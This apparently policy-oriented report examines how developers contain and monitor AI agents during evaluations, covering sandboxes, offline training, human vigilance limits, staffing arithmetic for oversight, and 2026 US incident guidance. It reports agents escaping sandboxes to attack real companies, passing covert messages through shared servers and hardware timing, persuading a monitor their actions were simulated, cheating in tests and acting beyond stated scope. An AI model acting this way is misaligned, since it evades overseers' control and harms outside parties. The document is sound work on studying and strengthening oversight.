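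Anthropic says testers need to attack their own monitors to find out whether biased reasoning can sway them. It is making its offline monitoring more robust, and in the meantime has added another classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these. It also concedes that more capable models may subvert its monitors.

OpenAI is more hopeful about the long run. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards improve as models do. A more capable model should be a better investigator, but success also depends on monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A better investigator may still do worse if agents leave less useful evidence.

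AISI has tracked monitorability in its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Developers can also damage these properties by accident. Anthropic tries not to train models on their own visible reasoning, because it fears this would teach them to hide their thinking, but in spring 2026 it discovered that it had done so in a fraction of its training runs. It has since added technical protections. If visible reasoning becomes less reliable, monitors will have to depend more on evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as network logs kept outside the sandbox.

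## The case for restricting what the agent can reach

A monitor can miss a harmful action, and the people it alerts can dismiss the alert. Some developers therefore conclude that a test should be safe even if nobody is watching it, with oversight as the second line of defence. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the test environments had been offline, as it had intended them to be.

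OpenAI now says frontier models should train offline given the current state of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet security, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). So OpenAI is restricting its agents partly because it doesn't yet trust its ability to monitor them.

### Ways to limit an agent

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, describes three things a tester can restrict: the tools the agent may use, its ability to escape the sandbox into the host computer, and its contact with other systems over a network. In AISI's design, the program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox and sends the agent's commands into it.

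OpenAI puts several barriers around each run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). The innermost is a container, which limits the files and programs the agent's code can see. For the deduplication task, this could be a single folder of customer records. Around the container is a virtual machine, which acts like a separate computer with its own operating system, so an agent that breaks out of the container still doesn't control the physical server. Firewalls and account permissions limit where the agent could go from that server. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

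Isolation also keeps runs separate from each other. Agents with permission to cooperate can share certain files or services, but nothing else. In July, agents that OpenAI meant to work alone exchanged messages through a shared package server. OpenAI has since removed shared services that could be vulnerable.

The strictest network limit is no connection. A looser one is a short list of permitted servers, such as one that supplies software libraries. An agent may use a permitted server to reach others, which is how OpenAI's agents got online before the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who adds a server to the list therefore has to consider what it can connect to.

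Passwords and access keys need similar care. In the deduplication example, someone left a password to the live customer database in the sandbox. With minimal credentials, the agent would have only the password for its own data, and that password would stop working when the run ended. OpenAI is also cutting back standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them.

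An agent can learn about the organisation running it from inside a sandbox, even without a password. In April 2026 AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

The remaining limit is a written scope, an instruction that lists the systems and methods the agent may use and whatever is off limits. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents contained one. The omission seems to have mattered for Claude Opus 4.7, which assumed a real company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the test network and the name matched. When Anthropic replayed parts of those runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went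 ahead much less often.

Other models are less responsive to a written scope. Anthropic built a hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in it roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so roughly 30% of the time. A written scope is worth having, and monitors need one to enforce, but unlike a firewall, it restrains only an agent that obeys it.

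### Who has cut off the internet

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models. OpenAI saved and indexed a large number of web pages, and its models now practise searching and browsing on this copy. 凤凰网 reports that all reinforcement learning on OpenAI's frontier models works this way. People at AI laboratories had recently called offline development almost unworkable, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Kurfürst's *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (2026). OpenAI's change is evidence against that, although the company said in August that its stricter security had brought great cost and delays.

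OpenAI tested the new barriers by having its strongest models, including the upcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, attack them. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to get online, cross internal boundaries and pass messages between runs that should have been separate. Some combined several software flaws to break out of virtual machines. Others sent signals between machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI then sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for the hidden signals.

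OpenAI ran one set of tests assuming that the sandbox and the monitoring had already failed. It built a copy of its environment, gave agents full control of the host computer, and supplied them with source code and information about vulnerabilities. Only the outer limits were left to keep the agents offline. In one test those limits failed because an agent used a permitted connection to an internal service and got that service to contact an outside address.

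OpenAI says the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This claim covers the barriers and the monitors together, so it doesn't establish that the environment would be safe without the monitors. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

OpenAI says it doesn't cut every outside connection because it needs some to collect performance data, keep logs and manage sign-ins. It also changes what it relies on as a model moves towards release, from sandboxes during research to alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using the model.

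Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October and will restore it only when it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026). Anthropic also said that its alignment training was not yet good enough for skills such as searching and using a computer. The announcement covers only evaluations, although Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Claude had also worked around websites' restrictions during internal use. Outside testers can still arrange internet access with Anthropic.

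AISI still allows internet access, but since its July incident it has committed to justifying it each time. Earlier that month, it had published an exercise in which frontier models searched its research platform for misconfigurations. That kind of search couldn't have prevented the incident, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

### What an offline test can miss

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical" for a realistic evaluation, because real attackers use the internet. In its scenario of a malicious employee who steals company data, a real attacker might look up the company's systems, search for leaked passwords and download tools suited to the software it runs. An agent that can't do any of this may fail at an early step, and the tester may conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is. Although a sealed test protects outsiders during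 the evaluation, it could therefore put them at more risk later, if the developer releases the model with weaker safeguards than it needs to people who do have internet access.

AISI's experience partly supports this. In 2025 it listed blocked internet access as a limitation of existing sandboxes, and noted that testers can't easily predict which tools an agent will need.

But the argument applies to controlled access, so it doesn't justify the accidental access in Irregular's own environments. In all four Anthropic incidents, the prompt told Claude it had no internet connection, so those tests were evidently supposed to work without one. Irregular gives no figures for how much lower a model scores offline. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company also gives few details of what it has fixed.

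Supporters of containment can reply that testers can bring much of the internet inside the barrier. A stored copy of the web, like OpenAI's, gives an agent real pages to search and read, and nothing the agent types reaches an outsider. But the copy lacks anything published after it was made, such as a report of a new software flaw that a real attacker could read. The agent also can't open an account on a live site, write to a stranger or find a page that nobody saved.

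Simulated services can respond to the agent. WebArena, an independent research project, offers a shopping site, a forum, a content management system and a platform for collaborative software development, all of which testers can run on their own machines. An agent can create a software project there, and the tester can check whether the right project now exists. These services lack variety, because the agent meets only the sites and flaws that someone built. People are even harder to simulate. In AISI's July tests, a real maintainer refused an agent's code and a bystander objected in public, and nobody had scripted either reaction.

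Simulations can still reveal dangerous behaviour. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But in OpenAI's own simulated tests, Astra had never gone after the forbidden targets. Together, these results suggest that we can learn little from a simulation about situations its designers left out.

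An agent may also behave differently if it suspects that its environment isn't real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. It was, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real internet. Training agents on a stored copy of the web could make such results harder to interpret. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. A model that had browsed only replicas would have more reason to make the same mistake.

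A tester could measure what an offline test misses by running part of it online with a person watching. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of 200 offline runs and 55% of 200 online runs. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25. With only 50 runs of each kind, the interval would include zero. But at ten hours each, 200 online runs would take 2,000 hours to watch, or about one person's working year. A tester could do this occasionally to calibrate the offline scores, but doing it before every release would be impractical.

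### Checking the barrier while the test runs

A barrier can be open without anyone knowing, as one was for months at Irregular. In September, a misconfigured DNS server gave an OpenAI model a way onto the internet.

A connection test before the run would have caught the fault at Irregular, but a setup can change after the check. Irregular points out that someone may register a real web address that matches a fictional company in an old test, and it wants to recheck its environments before each run. The agent can also change the setup while it works. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on the package server, so an inspection at the start would have become out of date.

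A small program inside the sandbox, separate from the agent, can keep checking that the sandbox is closed by trying to contact an outside address every few minutes and ending the run if it succeeds. It would find an open connection quickly, but could miss a route that only the agent had discovered. A log of outgoing traffic, kept where the agent can't edit it, can reveal such a route. Software can do both checks without a person reading the transcript.

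### What people still have to do

With containment, people do much of their work before the run. Someone has to decide which addresses and passwords the agent needs, write the scope, and confirm that the task can be solved within that scope. AISI meant its toolkit to help senior managers and technical leads make these decisions case by case, with stronger sandboxes for more capable models and riskier tests.

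People are still responsible for what happens inside the sandbox, both during and after the run. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a firewall doesn't stop an agent from cheating inside its sandbox. The agent's answers and code also leave the sandbox eventually, so someone has to check them before using them on a real system.

For the risk of escape, though, a developer with strong containment can watch less closely. Suppose an agent escapes in one run in 1,000, and a monitor misses one escape in ten. One run in 10,000 then contains an escape that nobody notices. Over 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed in July, that comes to about 14 unnoticed escapes. If the developer improves the barrier until agents escape in one run in 10,000, it gets the same 14 without any monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened containment to make up for oversight they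 don't trust enough, and both say that the restrictions can end when their safeguards or their control over agents improve.

The calculation assumes that the developer knows how often the barrier fails. Anthropic would presumably have estimated a failure rate near zero for Irregular's offline tests, but in some of them the connection was open from the start. Failures also come in clusters because one misconfiguration can expose every run that uses the same environment, so an average of 14 could mean none for months and then hundreds in a week.

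It also assumes the barrier and the monitor fail independently, but a single mistaken belief can make both fail. Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated, and Anthropic had also thought the agent could reach only a simulation.

The failure rate can also rise with each new model. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own, but that this may not hold for stronger models. OpenAI is using its own models to automate continuous tests of its barriers. This should keep its estimate current, but only for flaws those models can find. OpenAI still keeps the monitors under its November rules, despite its stronger barriers.

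## Whether human attention can keep up with longer and more numerous runs

Barriers and monitors reduce the number of runs that need a person's attention, but someone still has to read and interpret the alerts and watch the riskiest tests. Supporters of live watching, of monitors and of containment disagree mainly about how much that person will notice.

Irregular has published the most useful figures on how much work live oversight would involve. Each assessment involves thousands of simulations, with results due in 48 to 72 hours. Incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A person watching these runs would have to read an enormous amount of text and would almost never find an incident.

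### Staff, alerts and delay in numbers

Irregular doesn't say how long its runs last or how many happen at once, so the three examples below combine its figures with assumed ones, which are marked.

Suppose the results of an assessment are due in 72 hours. Assuming it has 5,000 runs of four hours each, the runs total 20,000 hours, so about 278 have to be under way at any moment. Assuming one person can follow four runs at once, the tester needs 70 people at a time. Assuming eight-hour shifts with no breaks, each of those 70 positions takes nine shifts to cover, which makes 630 shifts for one assessment.

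The number of runs one person can watch matters most, because nobody has measured it and it could plausibly be anywhere from one to 20. Four may already be too many, because if each agent acts every ten seconds (an assumed rate), the watcher has to follow an action every 2.5 seconds on average.

A watcher in this example covers eight runs per shift. If one run in 10,000 had an incident, that person would encounter one every 1,250 shifts, or about once in five years of full-time work. Irregular's actual rate is lower, so the wait would be longer.

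The second example assumes that a monitor reads 100,000 runs, catches 95% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs. Ten of the runs contain an incident, the maximum at Irregular's rate. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine or ten are real. If each alert takes 30 minutes to check, the time OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm, checking them all takes about 63 shifts. Watching the same runs live would take 12,500 shifts under the assumptions of the staffing example.

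The false alarm rate matters most in this case. Catching every incident would barely change the share of alerts that are real, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% of harmless runs would raise that share to almost 9%.

Longer runs make it harder to keep false alarms rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the monitor in its coding product wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The 0.4% is a rate per action, so if we assume that a run has 500 actions and that errors are independent, about 87% of harmless runs would contain at least one false alarm. To flag only 1% of those runs, a monitor could be wrong about only one harmless action in 50,000. Errors probably cluster in practice, which would reduce the share of runs with a false alarm, but a hacking test also contains far more suspicious-looking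 actions than ordinary coding does.

The third example is about delay. If an agent acts every ten seconds, it takes 360 actions in an hour, the longest time that OpenAI's August limits allow between a flag and a decision. At that pace, Claude Opus 4.7 would have needed less than eight minutes to go from finding a real company to downloading its users' email addresses, and about 16 minutes to delete an account.

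The time developers take to discover an incident matters more than the agent's speed. Speeds might vary tenfold, but discovery times in 2026 ranged from 15 minutes to several months. The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, since a single submitted form was enough to send the Philadelphia police a false tip.

| Example | Assumption changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | None | 70 people at a time, 630 shifts |
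| Staffing | One run per watcher | 278 people at a time, 2,502 shifts |
| Staffing | 20 runs per watcher | 14 people at a time, 126 shifts |
| Staffing | Ten-hour runs | 174 people at a time, 1,566 shifts |
| Staffing | Results due in 48 hours | 105 people at a time, 630 shifts |
| False alarms | None | 1,009 alerts, 0.9% real |
| False alarms | Monitor catches every incident | 1,010 alerts, 1.0% real |
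| False alarms | Monitor wrongly flags 0.1% | 109 alerts, 8.7% real |
| Delay | None | 360 actions |
| Delay | One action a minute | 60 actions |
| Delay | Response in 15 minutes | 90 actions |
| Delay | Response after three days | 25,920 actions |

### Attention during a long watch

The arithmetic assumes that people on shift pay attention. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a hand move around a dial in regular steps and report an occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

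*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of later experiments, which have largely reproduced the decline. It isn't inevitable, though. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

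Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, more reluctant to report one, or more prone to lapses of attention. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent studies in which reluctance and lapses predicted the decline more reliably than a reduced ability to distinguish signals did. That would be fairly good news for testers, because they can counter reluctance with a rule that staff must stop a run when they are unsure, and lapses with breaks.

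Watching a test run is easier than the tasks in these experiments in one way and harder in another. A double jump is gone in a moment, whereas a transcript stays on the screen, so a watcher whose attention drifts can scroll back. But some of the best-known results come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, and the watcher in the staffing example would wait years for one.

### Missing what is rare

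A separate line of research studies how people search still images, which is closer to reading transcripts and alerts because people can take as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell a target from a distractor did not reliably change. Professional radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices in this respect.

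The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons because they lacked data. Most studies used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and Irregular's incidents are at least 30 times rarer. The shift grew as targets became rarer within the tested range, but nobody knows whether the miss rate keeps rising when targets are as rare as Irregular's incidents.

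The effect also applies to people who only answer alerts. In the false-alarm example, less than 1% of the alerts are real. If reviewers dismissed 30% of the real ones, as in the laboratory, they would miss about three of the ten incidents, while the monitor would miss half of one on average. Improving the monitor's detection rate would then help much less than improving the reviewers' judgement or cutting the false alarms they have to read.

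Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. If they are right, a stricter rule about what counts as suspicious won't be enough, because the reviewer may not be thinking about the alert.

### Relying on a system that usually works

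People also monitor less carefully when an automated system rarely fails. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that it occurs in experts as well as novices. In one study it describes, people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. This makes live watching a less reliable backup for containment, because as a tester's barriers improve, the watcher sees fewer failures and becomes less likely to notice one.

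A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can happen in a real test. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if the system failed. The car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

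The operator had completed three weeks of training, had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had earned an award for her performance. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. Earlier on the same trip, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

The pedestrian had little other protection. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When it registered an emergency, it delayed braking for a second, partly so that the operator could take control. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving because that system's radar and Uber's own could interfere with each other. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the factory-fitted system avoided the collision in 17 of them. Uber had also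 reduced the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash.

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and says humans are "very poor at" monitoring automation for failures. It also blames Uber, whose supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. The checks between April 2017 and February 2018 still caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule.

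One crash can't show how often people stop paying attention while monitoring, and driving is a poor model for watching a hacking test. A driver has seconds to react to something easy to recognise, while a person watching an agent may have minutes but must first understand what the agent is doing. The most relevant part of the case is that Uber treated the operator as a safeguard without regularly checking whether she was watching.

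### How people supervise AI agents

Recent data on AI agents come mostly from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn here lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, so it can contain many actions.)

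Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but their reasons for interrupting had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, so most of these users were not supervising anything like a four-hour run. Across Anthropic's wider business, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as finding unknown software flaws.

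Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Such a high rate could mean that people have stopped reading the requests, but a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, because most are harmless.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands however long the session had lasted.

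The testers in the study also caught few of the dangerous commands that software missed, refusing only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Using both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0%, with auto mode alone, to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were working in an artificial environment, on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Clearly dangerous commands are also the kind the software is good at catching. Auto mode did much worse in a real incident, blocking only 7% of the actions of Anthropic's internal research model. Still, even if careful developers' true catch rate were three times higher, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

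Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

### Whether trained test staff would do better

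None of these studies involved trained evaluation staff monitoring a live test run. Such staff have advantages over a programmer approving commands because their main job is to look for problems, they know what the test permits, and they don't need the agent to finish its task.

Training improves detection. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners found more threats than novices did, even when the novices had an automated aid. But trained people still seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these are the worst rates reported, not typical ones.

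The existing job closest to overseeing these runs is probably that of a network security analyst, who has to investigate alerts one by one. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this work as tedious and monotonous, and says most alerts are false positives. OpenAI's on-call staff were in a similar position in June, when they let a flagged hacking test continue.

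The 13.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied directly to test staff. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to them, because it appears both in approvals of agents' actions and in decades of vigilance research. Testers who plan to rely on human overseers should assume that the overseers will perform worse as a shift goes on, and should measure by how much.

### Remedies for overload

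Watching only the riskiest runs is the simplest way to reduce the load. If the tester in the staffing example picked 5% of the runs (assumed) and gave each its own watcher, the work would fall from 630 shifts to about 125. If that 5% contained half of all incidents (assumed), incidents would be ten times as common per watched run as across all runs, which should help watchers notice them. But the tester would need to know in advance which runs are risky, and at Irregular nearly all runs of the same scenario stayed within bounds.

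Summaries let a person follow more runs by reading less of each one, but an AI summariser, like an AI monitor, may accept the agent's own account of what it did. To avoid this, Anthropic lets auto mode's checker read only the user's messages and the agent's actions. A summariser for human overseers could use the same material, plus network records.

Some evidence suggests that people engage more with a short account of what an agent intends to do. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

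Pausing at checkpoints, such as the agent's first contact with a new address, removes the problem of delay because the agent waits while the person reads. If each of the 5,000 runs paused twice and each decision took five minutes (both figures are assumed), the 10,000 decisions would fill about 104 shifts, a sixth of what live watching needs. However, each reviewer would make 96 decisions per shift, and Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Checkpoints therefore need to be rare, and reviewers need to change tasks well before the end of a shift.

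An agent can also pause itself. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This requires no attention from the supervisor until the agent asks its question. It doesn't help when an agent is confident and wrong, like the ones that decided a real company must be part of the exercise.

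Planted test alerts have the best experimental support, though mostly from simple tasks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. For some students, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a known target into 250 ordinary ones and showed where the target was after each response. These students found more of the real targets than the others did. Airports already use a similar method, inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

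In the false-alarm example, planting about 100 alerts would raise the share worth escalating from 1% to 10% and add about 10% to the staff's work. The tester would also learn how many alerts its staff miss, which is useful even if detection doesn't improve.

The main limitation is that the benefit depends on how closely the planted targets resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two kinds of target, the planted ones mainly helped them find targets of the same kind. Alerts modelled on the Hugging Face attack might prepare staff to notice another break-in but not a false police tip. The evidence from medicine is also less favourable, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments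 in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. More false alarms may be acceptable in a test that can be repeated, but less so in a training run that takes weeks.

Running fewer agents at once limits how much can go wrong before anyone reacts, but it doesn't save labour. With ten watchers on duty and four runs each, the 5,000 runs would take about 21 days instead of three and still need 5,000 hours of watching. A tester with a 72-hour deadline would need the developer's agreement to do this. Reducing the total number of runs would save labour but make the results less precise.

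Uber's changes after the Tempe crash suggest what serious live watching would require. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The NTSB said the second operator and the live attention checks begin to address the problem. If the tester in the staffing example put two people at each post and limited them to four hours, 630 eight-hour shifts would become about 2,500 four-hour shifts. That might be reasonable for a few dangerous tests, but not for every run.

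### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could safely test how well people monitor live runs by replaying recorded runs at their original speed to trained evaluation staff. Some recordings would contain a planted breach, such as an agent contacting a real company. The staff would have a working stop button and the same list of permitted targets they normally use. They would know that the study included breaches, but not when to expect one.

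The researchers would assign shifts at random to one of three arrangements: watching one run, watching four, or answering a monitor's alerts. They would record how many breaches staff stopped, how many harmful actions the agent took before staff stopped it, and how many harmless runs staff stopped by mistake. The monitor should also read every recording people watch, so the researchers can count the breaches that only a person caught.

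The main difficulty in comparing oversight arrangements is that breaches are rare. To distinguish an arrangement that catches 80% of breaches from one that catches 60%, the researchers would need about 82 breaches in each (for 80% statistical power at the usual 5% threshold), and more if the same people work several shifts. That would take 82 shifts per arrangement at one breach per shift, 820 at one breach every ten shifts, and more than 100,000 at Irregular's rate.

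A direct test at realistic rates is therefore impractical, but the researchers could compare the two higher rates. If people caught nearly as large a share of breaches at one in ten shifts as at one per shift, including some the monitor had missed, the case for live watching would be much stronger. If they caught a much smaller share, they would probably do even worse in real tests. Testers would then do better to have software stop the run and a person investigate afterwards.

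## Who checks that the rules are followed

A monitoring rule has no effect on a run that staff leave out of monitoring, such as the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Software can enforce the rule by blocking any run that has no monitor. An organisation can also assign particular staff to review runs and give them the power to stop them. Auditors, regulators and legal disclosure requirements add outside pressure.

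### What each organisation has documented

With full technical enforcement, the program that launches runs would require a named monitor for each run. It would send the monitor a test message and let the model produce output only after the monitor answered correctly. If the monitor later stopped responding, the program would pause the run. Nobody would have to remember the rule, but someone would still have to make sure that staff couldn't launch runs another way.

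OpenAI's Control Room, which refuses output to any job without permission, comes closest to this. But unless OpenAI ties permission to monitoring, a permitted job could run while no monitor is reading it. Anthropic's classifier works only where Anthropic has installed it, and at the end of August the company was still building controls to stop employees from bypassing such protections.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a response plan for AI safety incidents, with procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. OpenAI expects to hear of incidents from automated monitoring and its own employees, but also from users, regulators and the press, which fits how several of the 2026 cases came to light. A retrospective after an investigation is optional, since OpenAI "may" hold one "if needed". The description of the plan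 refers to "appropriate internal teams" but doesn't name anyone who can stop the work.

| | Technical | Organisational | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Control Room; automatic stop if a model in research reaches the internet | Three teams receive urgent alerts; safety review before each stage; incident response plan | Agreements with four outside assessors; California and EU law |
| Anthropic | Classifier blocks escapes in internal cyber evaluations | Manual review of some high-risk environments; stricter criteria for dismissing flags | METR's reviews; pledge to host evaluators; California and EU law |
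| AISI | Real-time monitoring of its riskiest cyber tests | Case-by-case justification of internet access | Its own public incident reports |
| Irregular | Plans to recheck environments before each run | Promise of more manual review | Conditions set by the developers whose models it tests |

The explanations that Meta and Google gave for their incidents don't tell an outsider who checks such runs now.

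### Guidance from three US agencies

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for training and evaluation. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects national security systems, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", the term the government now prefers.

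The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long-horizon tasks "with limited human supervision". They therefore treat having few human supervisors as normal for this work. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's limits on the task or its measures for human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, so breaking an unwritten one can count. That matters for a case like AISI's, where the testers hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. An action can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

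An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page, for example, the agencies don't treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident. Their examples of control incidents include unauthorised messages to outsiders, financial transactions and the movement of physical machinery. They also include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error, so a faulty setup doesn't by itself take a case outside the definition. Claude's attacks on real companies from Irregular's environments could therefore still qualify, although one could argue that Claude was following instructions because its task was to attack.

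A press release from the NSA (2026) describes a control incident more loosely than the guidance does, as significant behaviour by an agent that affects the real world and goes beyond what the user intended. A tester who relied on the press release might not count a case where an agent disabled its monitor inside a sealed sandbox, even though this would be a control incident under the guidance.

A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet through a package server on 8 May was at least a near-miss. Agents succeeded less than three weeks later. Testers who record only successful escapes miss this kind of warning.

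### Monitoring, shutdown and reporting in the guidance

Two of the ten practices concern detection. Testers should monitor for unexpected activity, and they should validate and secure the monitors. The agencies also recommend several preparatory measures that support both practices. Testers should send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and should look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. They should also have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The agencies would allow AI systems to do this only where an action outside the permitted scope couldn't harm critical systems.

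Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on such systems in their tests because of the volume of data. If he is right, the disagreement is about normal industry practice, and testers following the advice would have to find work that people can do at that scale. Testing the monitors is a good candidate because it takes far less labour than reading the runs.

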